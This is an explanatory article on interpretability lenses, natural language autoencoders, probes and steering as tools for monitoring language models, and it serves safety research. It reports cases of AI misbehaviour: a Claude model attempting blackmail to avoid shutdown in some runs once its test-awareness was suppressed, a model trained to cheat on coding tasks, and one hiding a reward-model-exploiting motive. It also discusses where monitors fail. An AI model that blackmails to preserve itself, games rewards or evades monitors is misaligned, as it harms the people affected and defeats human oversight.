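If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this becomes the logit lens again.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text depends on how that text uses a concept. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" may mostly raise the score of "eight". Over a thousand unrelated texts, each such specific effect contributes little to the average. The main effect shared across the texts is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider" at some point. So $J_\ell$ maps layer $\ell$'s direction for "spider" onto the direction that $W_U$ decodes as "spider", a change of coordinates that the logit lens leaves out.

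It also helps to build the lens around later tokens as well as the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments on the work that Anthropic invited from outside experts. When a sentence begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models typically retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", several tokens before they output it. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", so a lens built only around the next word will tend to miss it.

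### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

A toy model with three numbers in its stream shows how the lenses differ. Suppose $W_U$ uses the first number as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight", and ignores the third. At layer 20, the first two numbers are zero and the third, $x$, is 1 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise. The later layers add $2x$ to the first number. They also add 5 to the second number whenever $x$ is above 0.5, because every text in this example contains a question about legs.

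The logit lens reads the first two numbers at layer 20, which are both zero. For the tuned lens, suppose we fit the translation by ordinary regression and ignore normalisation. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the final scores go from (0, 0) to (2, 5), so the fitted translation gives "spider" a 2 and "eight" a 5. The Jacobian uses only tiny changes in $x$. Around 0 or 1, these never cross the threshold of 0.5, so they don't change the score for "eight".

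| Lens at layer 20, with $x = 1$ | Score for "spider" | Score for "eight" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 2 | 5 |
| Jacobian lens | 2 | 0 |

Nanda explains the tuned lens's weakness in essentially this way. Regression picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including the results of computation the model hasn't done yet, while a very small change to the activations isn't enough to trigger that computation. Real models have fewer clean thresholds, so some of the later computation will still affect the Jacobian.

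Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt that require an intermediate step that is in neither the prompt nor the next word. In one example, the answer was "red" and the unstated step was "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

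The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate steps best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and larger for the other four, which included poetry and arithmetic. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on poetry and word associations. For these two, the researchers took the readings at a line break or a full stop, where the next token carries little information about the content.

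The order changes when the test is predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens through most of the model. Anyone who chooses a lens by how well it predicts the output will therefore choose the tuned lens, which Gurnee and colleagues found least useful for reading unspoken steps.

They also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect. The lens's advantage in prediction came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens can therefore produce sensible-looking words at 20% depth while hardly using the activation.

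Of the other two lenses, the Jacobian lens showed relevant words earlier in a test on a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. The gap on this single prompt is about five layers, or 15% of the model's depth.

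### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, names of concepts through a long middle stretch, and the next token at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top result was "orange" over a range of middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. A monitor reading just the last few layers would have learned only that the model was about to finish spelling "crookedly".

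The choice of middle layer also matters. When the side task was to compute 3² − 2, the lists went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven" as depth increased. A monitor that reads only one layer may catch the intermediate result or the final one and miss the other.

To locate the boundaries, the researchers first compared the layers. At each layer, the Jacobian lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary (the rows of $W_U J_\ell$). They measured how similar the directions for different tokens were at each layer, then compared this pattern of similarities across layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small final one.

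Other measurements changed at about the same depths. One was how often the lens's top words include the token the model actually predicts. Another was excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a few words stand out from the rest. With $s$ for a token's score, $\mu$ for the mean score and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

This measure is zero when the scores follow a bell curve, as random noise would, and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. The researchers also measured how often nearby tokens share the same top word, compared with shuffled positions, and how many of the stream's dimensions the lens's directions fill.

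| Measurement | First third | Middle layers | Last few layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence of the top word | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| Dimensions the lens directions fill | few | most | slightly more |

Gurnee and colleagues use this evidence to place the boundaries at about 38% and 92% depth. They took readings at only 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart, so the first boundary could lie between 33% and 38%. They warn that the wide spacing also makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

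When a word stays near the top of the list over many tokens, a monitor has several chances to catch it. A monitor that samples only some tokens therefore misses less in the middle layers than in the final layers, where the list changes with every token.

### A test that does not rely on the lens

All of these measurements use the Jacobian lens's own directions, so the first boundary might come from a flaw in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that reads the activations directly. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

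$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model gets pure country B, at $\alpha = 1$ pure country A, and in between an artificial blend that no real text contains. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation $h(\alpha)$ had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}$$

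In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a blend of two countries at the input was still a blend in the activation. From around 38% depth, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$, so the model had turned the blend into one country or the other.

An average could hide what happens in individual sentences, so the researchers also looked at the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. If the model kept the ambiguity, most sentences should have a share near 0.5. Most did in early layers, but by the middle of the 38–92% band, most had a share close to 0 or 1.

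The change happens over a range of layers rather than at a single boundary. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share climbs from 10% to 90% shrinks steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, and a little earlier in the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens can express than in the rest. About halfway up the model, that part has clearly settled on one country in most sentences, while many of the remaining components are still near the middle.

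The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had asked for such a test. They helped develop the theory that inspired Anthropic's study. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it abruptly and completely enters a shared workspace in the brain. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that Anthropic had not shown this all-or-nothing entry, and proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength. They now accept that the added results show a quick transition to one of the two possibilities, but still consider the comparison with human limits on the workspace unsettled.

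Even without the theory, the result is useful for placing a monitor, because it gives reason to expect that a reading taken above 38% depth in this model reflects a settled interpretation. This is less certain for ordinary ambiguous words. A word such as "bank" enters the model as one normal vector, and the model has to determine its meaning from the surrounding text.

### Silence in the early layers

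The mixed-country test shows that something changes near 38% depth, but a lens could still in principle read something in the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. The early layers may lack concepts in a form the model could put into words, or they may contain such concepts in a format that the Jacobian lens fails to translate, because the lens averages over everything the model does between an early layer and the last.

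One detail in their data suggests that the lens has trouble in the early layers. Its directions for the whole vocabulary fill only a few of the stream's dimensions there, so they barely distinguish one word from another. That could happen if the effect of an early activation varies so much between texts that most of it averages out. The lens still recovers some information in these layers, since for unmixed inputs the country's name began to appear in the lists after only a few layers.

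A meaningless word list at 25% depth is poor evidence that a trained probe would find nothing there. Apollo's deception probes scored 0.96 or more at 27.5% depth in a Llama model, which would be well inside the silent region in Claude. The two models may divide their layers differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

### Choosing a layer and a token by loudness

If a lens shows where words about a property become prominent, it might replace the layer sweep, or at least narrow it. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this idea with a score they call J-lens loudness. For a property $s$, they collect a set of related tokens $V_s$ and add up the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gives them:

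$$\text{loudness}_s(h_{\ell,t}) = \log \sum_{v \in V_s} \text{Jacobian lens}(h_{\ell,t})_v$$

If the lens gives "left", "right" and "up" probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 at some layer, the sum is 0.35 and the loudness is −1.05. At a layer where the sum is 0.01, the loudness is −4.6. The method needs no labelled examples. It picks the layer with the highest average loudness and then, within each text, the loudest tokens at that layer.

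The researchers tried it on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while each navigated small mazes drawn as grids of text characters. The models reasoned in writing and then moved up, down, left or right. To get labels, the researchers cut the reasoning off at a given token and forced the model to choose a move. They then trained probes to predict that move from the activation at the token, and compared the loudest layer with a sweep over nearly all layers. The accuracies reported below are averages over the four moves, so guessing gives 0.25.

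| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loudest layer | 15 of 24 | 27 of 40 |
| Best layer in the sweep | 17 | 27 |
| Linear probe at the loudest layer | 0.800 | 0.507 |
| Linear probe at the best layer | 0.818 | 0.507 |
| Gain from loud tokens over random ones | 0.12 to 0.16 | up to 0.25 |

The match with the sweep is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so almost any middle layer would have worked. In Qwen, the researchers had fitted the Jacobian lens at only nine layers, so they could use loudness to choose only among those. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by loudness is not clearly better than taking a middle layer.

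Loudness was much more useful for choosing tokens than for choosing layers. Probes did better on loud tokens than on random ones at every layer, even though the researchers ranked the tokens at only one layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, reading the right tokens gained at least 0.12, while moving from the loudest layer to the best one gained less than 0.02.

Accuracy still rose with loudness in both models after the researchers removed all direction words, such as "left", and the two tokens on either side of each, so these words alone do not explain the result. The researchers also tried labels that did not depend on the model's answers: whether the goal lay to the agent's left or right. In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes trained on loud tokens had an accuracy of 0.60 on the quietest tenth of tokens and 0.91 on the loudest tenth. By contrast, loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict how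 well a probe could read the direction.

The word lists were almost useless for predicting the move. Choosing whichever of the four moves the lens ranked highest gave an accuracy of 0.27 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.33 in Qwen. The lens could show that an activation was related to direction, but identifying which direction required a trained probe. The study covers one type of maze and one property, because probing for the maze's layout failed at nearly every kind of token. Loudness is still untested as a way to find the right tokens for deception, which has no comparably clear vocabulary.

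Gurnee and colleagues used a similar score as a detector. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" across the middle layers of Claude Opus 4.6 and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". With an AUROC of 0.853, the score identified points where a natural language autoencoder had indicated that the model was aware of being tested but had not said so. But the autoencoder's indications are themselves uncertain, and Nanda considers the evidence fairly impressive but not conclusive. Transcripts from only 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than real coding sessions.

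### A logit lens that contradicts the model's answers

Reading a layer in words can be badly misleading at the wrong depth, as a study of a medical model found. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied MedGemma-27B, a 62-layer model that takes images and text. They asked it yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with or without the written radiology report, and then swapped the X-ray for another while keeping the text the same. Over 44,786 trials, they used the logit lens at each layer to see whether "yes" or "no" scored higher.

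At layer 25 (40% depth), the lens's answer matched the model's final answer in 55% of trials with the report and 67% without it. That was no better than always guessing the model's more common answer. The lens did not reliably match the final answer until layer 46 (74% depth), where the two agreed in 95% of trials with the report and 93% without it.

The readings before layer 46 were misleading. The table gives the share of trials in which swapping the X-ray changed the answer.

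| Where the answer comes from | With the report | Without the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens at layer 25 | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Model's output | 4.7% | 17.1% |

Judging by layer 25, the image affects the model mainly when a report is also available, but the image affects the output less when there is a report. Because of this conflict, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues draw no conclusions about depth from the lens.

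The researchers also tried a tuned lens. On two smaller sets of medical questions, its accuracy was 66% and 67%, against 71% and 73% for the logit lens. However, they compared the lenses at the final layer, where the logit lens reproduces the model's own output and no translation is needed. The lower scores therefore suggest that the tuned lens was poorly fitted, but they don't show which lens reads the middle layers better. The researchers did not try the Jacobian lens.

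To find out at which layers the model uses the report, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked attention, from a chosen layer upwards, from the other text positions to the report's tokens. They then counted how often swapping the X-ray changed the answer. In the 400 cases they tested, which used a narrower set of questions, swapping the X-ray changed the answer 1.5% of the time with the report and 12% of the time without it.

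| Layer where the block starts | Answers that change with the X-ray |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.75% |
| 20 | 12.25% |
| 22 | 14.00% |
| 28 | 2.00% |
| 32 and above | about 1.5% |

A block that started at layer 28 or later had little effect. By then, the model had apparently copied the relevant information from the report to other positions. The logit lens did not begin to track the answer until layer 46, so a monitor based on it would have missed the report's influence for nearly 20 layers.

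The exact layer is uncertain, because blocking attention can change answers just by disrupting the model. Blocking the question instead of the report also changed answers when the block started between layers 22 and 27, so the researchers restrict their claim about the report to blocks starting at layers 0 to 20. Blocking one layer at a time never raised the rate above 2.5%, so no single layer mattered much.

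The study is a warning about the logit lens in particular. It fits what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, where the logit lens started to give useful intermediate words only from about 62% depth. The study also shows a check any builder can run. If a lens is supposed to reveal the model's answer at some layer, its reading there should predict the model's final answer better than guessing the same answer every time. Intermediate steps need a different check, because a correct reading of one, such as "Mars", should not match the final answer, "red".

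### Replications on open models

The three-region result comes from Anthropic's own models, and there is still little outside evidence for it. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. Comparing the model's layers with each other, they again found blocks, but less distinct ones. The middle seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands, making four or five in total. Dimofte and colleagues' loudness curves are also broadly consistent with the result, with a broad peak in the middle layers and a steep fall in the last few. Neither finding justifies applying the 38% and 92% figures to another model.

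Nanda's group reproduced some of the other findings. The lens showed unspoken intermediate words in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, and swapping one word's direction for another's had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

For multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate word changed the answer, as it had in Claude, but swapping the answer word directly worked better in every case. The intermediate swap may have worked only because the directions for words like "France" and "Paris" overlap, so that changing "France" also changes "Paris". The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model went through France to get to Paris. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word worked much better in the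 layers between the two steps, which overlap alone can't easily explain.

Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He is less sure of some details of how these results are organised across layers, and expects some of those details to differ between models. He also expects the lens to miss important things and produce false alarms, so he recommends using it to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour rather than confirm them. The lens is therefore better suited to an investigator reading a suspicious transcript than to a monitor that has to raise alarms on its own.

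Making a lens takes little enough computation to repeat for each new model. It requires one backward pass per text for every number in the residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Nanda's group made a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four texts, in about an hour on eight GPUs. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely.

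Their most interesting finding depended on Qwen's vocabulary, which contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens gave 什么意思 ("what meaning"), followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Similar phrases appeared at crossword clues, puns and gibberish. When the researchers steered against the directions for these phrases, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often, which suggests that these directions help the model identify the kind of text it is processing. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar states, but their vocabularies have no single token for the lens to show.

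## What word-based readings miss even in the middle layers

A lens in the middle layers avoids the noise of the early layers and the next-word predictions of the final ones, but it still captures only a small part of each activation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how large that part is and found that some tasks don't depend on it. If a model misbehaved as automatically as it performs those tasks, a lens might show nothing unusual at any depth.

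### How much of an activation the lens can express

The Jacobian lens has more directions at each layer, one per vocabulary token, than the residual stream has numbers, so a big enough mixture of them can reproduce any activation whatsoever. To get a meaningful measure of what the lens can express, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. With $d_{\ell,v}$ for the direction of token $v$ at layer $\ell$, they look for the best fit of the form

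$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{v \in S} c_v\, d_{\ell,v}, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \quad |S| \le 25$$

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce. An activation's J-space component is the sum closest to that activation, and whatever remains after subtracting it lies outside the J-space.

The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding directions until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. They reached that point almost immediately in the first third of the layers, and typically after about 25 directions in the middle layers. Those 25 never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Variance is proportional to squared length, so a component with 10% of the variance is about a third as long as the whole activation ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$).

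Twenty-five active directions usually represent far fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at each comma included only about six of the words read so far, even when the results from all the middle layers were combined. At a single layer, it included only one or two. A monitor that reads one layer can therefore easily miss a concept from a few words earlier. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet.

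### Splitting a concept into two parts

The J-space's small size matters little unless the rest of the activation affects behaviour. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into a J-space component, made of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

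The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. While it did so, they replaced its chosen item with another, using only one part of the concept vectors at a time. They scaled every change to the same size so that the remainder could not have a larger effect just because it was longer.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reaches the model's top five answers |
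| --- | --- |
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

This is less surprising than it looks, because the lens directions are defined as the ones that push the model towards saying particular words. A second experiment, on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, is more informative. The researchers built a vector for the intermediate concept, such as "China", from prompts that imply it in different ways. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

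Later layers may convert the remainder into lens directions. This could explain the 28% success rate, which seems high for something outside the part the model reasons with. For example, adding the remainder of the "France" vector at one layer may cause a later layer to produce the lens direction for "France", which then changes the answer.

The researchers checked this with a control called clamping. They first ran the model unchanged and recorded the strength of the relevant lens directions at each token and layer. Then they ran it again with the remainders swapped, holding those directions at their recorded values. The remainder could still affect everything else in the model, but could no longer act through the corresponding words. The swap's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, and in the naming experiment from 5% to zero.

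When a model names a concept or reasons with it in several steps, then, the lens reads the part that matters most, as long as it is applied after any such conversion. This should help people catch a model that silently works out a plan. But much of what a model does is neither naming nor multi-step reasoning. After the researchers removed the strongest lens directions across the middle layers, the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

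### Line breaks and Spanish text

Line length is the clearest case of information that the model uses but the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model short passages with line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a passage properly, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line. The researchers compared this task with two questions, one that asks for the count directly and one that requires it for a further step. They also tried swapping each lens direction that represents a number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, at every token.

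| Task | Numbers in the lens's top three | Normal result | Result after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | none | line breaks at about the right column | no change |
| Give the character count | at 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | at more than 20 tokens | F | S |

These results are for one passage, but the pattern held across all eleven. The model must represent the length of the line somehow, or it could not break lines in the right place. But the length doesn't appear as words in the lens unless a question requires it, so a monitor looking for numbers there would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't counting.

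The other experiment used eight passages that never name the language they are written in. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. The researchers swapped it for "French" across the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text.

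This is a different problem for a monitor, because the lens shows the right word but the model isn't relying on it for the task. The evidence is a little weaker than for line breaks, since the swap covered only the question, and the model could still draw on the passage's original activations when continuing the passage. The line-break experiment rules out that explanation because the swap covered every token.

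Anthropic's short research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares tasks that bypass the J-space to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show how to predict which tasks these will be, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no test for this either.

### The blackmail audit

The lens did reveal a good deal in a safety test where one might expect deliberate reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens gave "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail", at the emails about the affair. At the shutdown announcement it gave "threat", "survival" and "shutdown".

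The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so an alarm triggered by these words would have predicted its behaviour poorly. The words show that the model had recognised an opportunity for blackmail, as a human reader of the emails would.

The lens also gave "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To test whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 related tokens, including "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 (7%). So the words were connected to something that affected the model's behaviour, although it still declined in the large majority of runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. In most of the original runs, the written reasoning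 would also have revealed the suspicion, but the lens revealed it earlier and provided a way to test its effect.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful plans may not always show up like this. If a model can break lines without any number appearing in the lens, it might also misbehave in ways that training has reinforced often enough without any telltale word appearing there.

One of their own experiments gives some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, first with documents describing the cheats and then with reinforcement learning. At the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common after the training on documents and became more so after reinforcement learning, so more practice did not hide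 them. But models practise breaking lines on enormous amounts of text, and this model's cheating may never have become as routine. The lens also showed no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to coding.

### Concepts longer than one token

Even when the model could put a concept into words, the lens may have no single entry for it. "Prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears in the lens's list as two separate tokens, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other, so if it contains "user", "model" and "deceive", we can't tell who is deceiving whom.

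Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the vocabulary limit with a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages and turned the average into a direction that distinguishes the word from the others. On the blackmail emails, this lens gave "blackmail" in full. In tests with unspoken intermediate words of one to four tokens, it did about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words.

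Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A small set of words also appears near the top of its lists for no apparent reason. Someone has to choose its vocabulary beforehand, which rules out most phrases.

### Natural language autoencoders

A more ambitious reply is to describe the activation in sentences, which is what the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do. Anthropic published them in May 2026. The verbalizer, $V$, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, $R$, which rebuilds the activation from it, are both modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens. Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction:

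$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_\ell - R(V(h_\ell))\big\|^2$$

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. So the researchers first have another Claude model read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They fine-tune both copies on these guesses, then train them to reconstruct activations. After training, the NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

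Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs indicated Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

Depth still matters because each NLA reads a single layer. Most NLAs in the study read a layer two-thirds of the way up, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the midpoint to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed the reason for them. Descriptions from the NLA near the midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs at the two-thirds layer often mentioned the individual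 habits but not reward models. With an NLA and no access to the training data, an automated investigator found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, Anthropic reports, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions are also frequently wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, on ordinary text, 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the general theme were plausible, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens, since repeated claims were more often true. This helps with claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked that way, and repetition may not make them more likely to be true.

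A good reconstruction doesn't show that an NLA's explanation is true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one that started from Claude's normal guesses and one that started from guesses Claude had made false on purpose.

| Starting guesses | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
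| Normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, though nearly everything the second one writes is implausible. Training even made the normal NLA's claims less plausible, down from 21% at the start. This is probably because a few correct pieces of information account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last token of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that token, still explained 67% of the variance. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims. But it explains less variance (61%), so the training score is a poor measure of truthfulness.

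NLAs can also miss what researchers use them to find. In the blackmail test, NLA descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had applied the NLA to only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Reading every token in a long transcript is impractical because the NLA takes hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

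### What a trained probe can still recover

A trained probe can detect information that isn't in words. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with probes for four simple properties, including the tense of a sentence and the programming language of a piece of code. They removed the J-space component from each probe, so it could use only what the lens leaves out. A sentence written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

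They also found the reverse when they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved, although real Python code moved it a lot. Users who can write whatever they like in a prompt can therefore make words appear in the lens without changing what the model has recognised about the text. The test used only 24 examples per property, and none of the properties was as complicated as deception. Still, it shows that a probe can distinguish what the text is from what the model has merely been told to imagine.

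Some safety-relevant information may never take a form the model can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A model may be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations, and the researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find it.

A linear probe also takes little enough compute to run on every token, but its builder has to know what to look for. The researchers who traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data had no reason to build a probe for "the user is secretly a Russian speaker". They got the idea from an NLA's descriptions.

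## How the effect of steering depends on depth

A model can carry information that barely affects its behavior. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced pictures with plain black images, then asked nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, about the pictures. In eight of the models, a probe separated black images from real ones with at least 99.6% accuracy at every layer. Yet the share of black images for which a model made up an answer ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across the nine. Steering along the probe's direction can test whether a model uses the information the probe detects, but the result depends heavily on the layer.

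### Steering as a test of a probe

Steering at layer $\ell$ changes the stream to

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Here $v_\ell$ is a direction of length 1, often the difference between two classes' average activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. To compare layers fairly, researchers tie the strength to the length of the stream:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\, \|h_\ell\|\, v_\ell$$

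With $\alpha = 0.12$, the added vector is 12% as long as the stream at whichever layer receives it.

If steering along a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause that behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on it. To show that it does, the designer has to remove the direction and check that the behaviour weakens more than it does after an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

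Steering can distinguish between two directions that get similar probe scores. In their owl experiment, Vo and colleagues built one direction from the contrast between prompts about owls and prompts about dolphins, and a decoy from two sets of dolphin prompts. The tenth-generation models had moved about equally far along both (11.8 to 14.3 units for the owl direction and 11.7 to 12.2 for the decoy). Judged by probe scores alone, the two would have been equally good evidence. But steering the original model with the owl direction made it mention owls in up to 100% of answers, while the rate with the decoy never exceeded 1.3%.

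Steering too strongly can hide an effect. With another owl direction, raising the strength from 225 to 300 at layer 26 cut owl mentions from 66% to 14%, because the text had become too degraded to contain the word. A steering sweep therefore needs to test several strengths and check the quality of the text.

### An owl direction that is readable at every layer

The later generations had positive probe scores on every prompt at all 28 layers when measured with the direction built from the owl-trained teachers. Steering with that direction worked only at layers near the top. In a first run at four layers, the original model mentioned owls in 1 of 300 answers at layer 8, 4 at layer 14, 6 at layer 16 and 225 at layer 24. Vo and colleagues then steered at each of the 28 layers in turn, at about the same relative strength, using a direction rebuilt from that layer's activations.

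| Steered layer | Depth | Answers mentioning an owl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 20 | 4–71% | 2% or less |
| 21 | 75% | 11.7% |
| 22 | 79% | 19.7% |
| 23 | 82% | 29.7% |
| 24 | 86% | 72.0% |
| 25 | 89% | 80.0% |
| 26 | 93% | 98.3% |
| 27 | 96% | 51.0% |
| 28 | 100% | 7.7% |

The researchers scaled the vector to each layer's average stream length, so the push was as strong at the lower layers as at the higher ones, relative to the stream. Steering at layer 16 didn't make the model talk about owls, but it did shorten the answers to 86% of their normal length, compared with 81% at layer 26.

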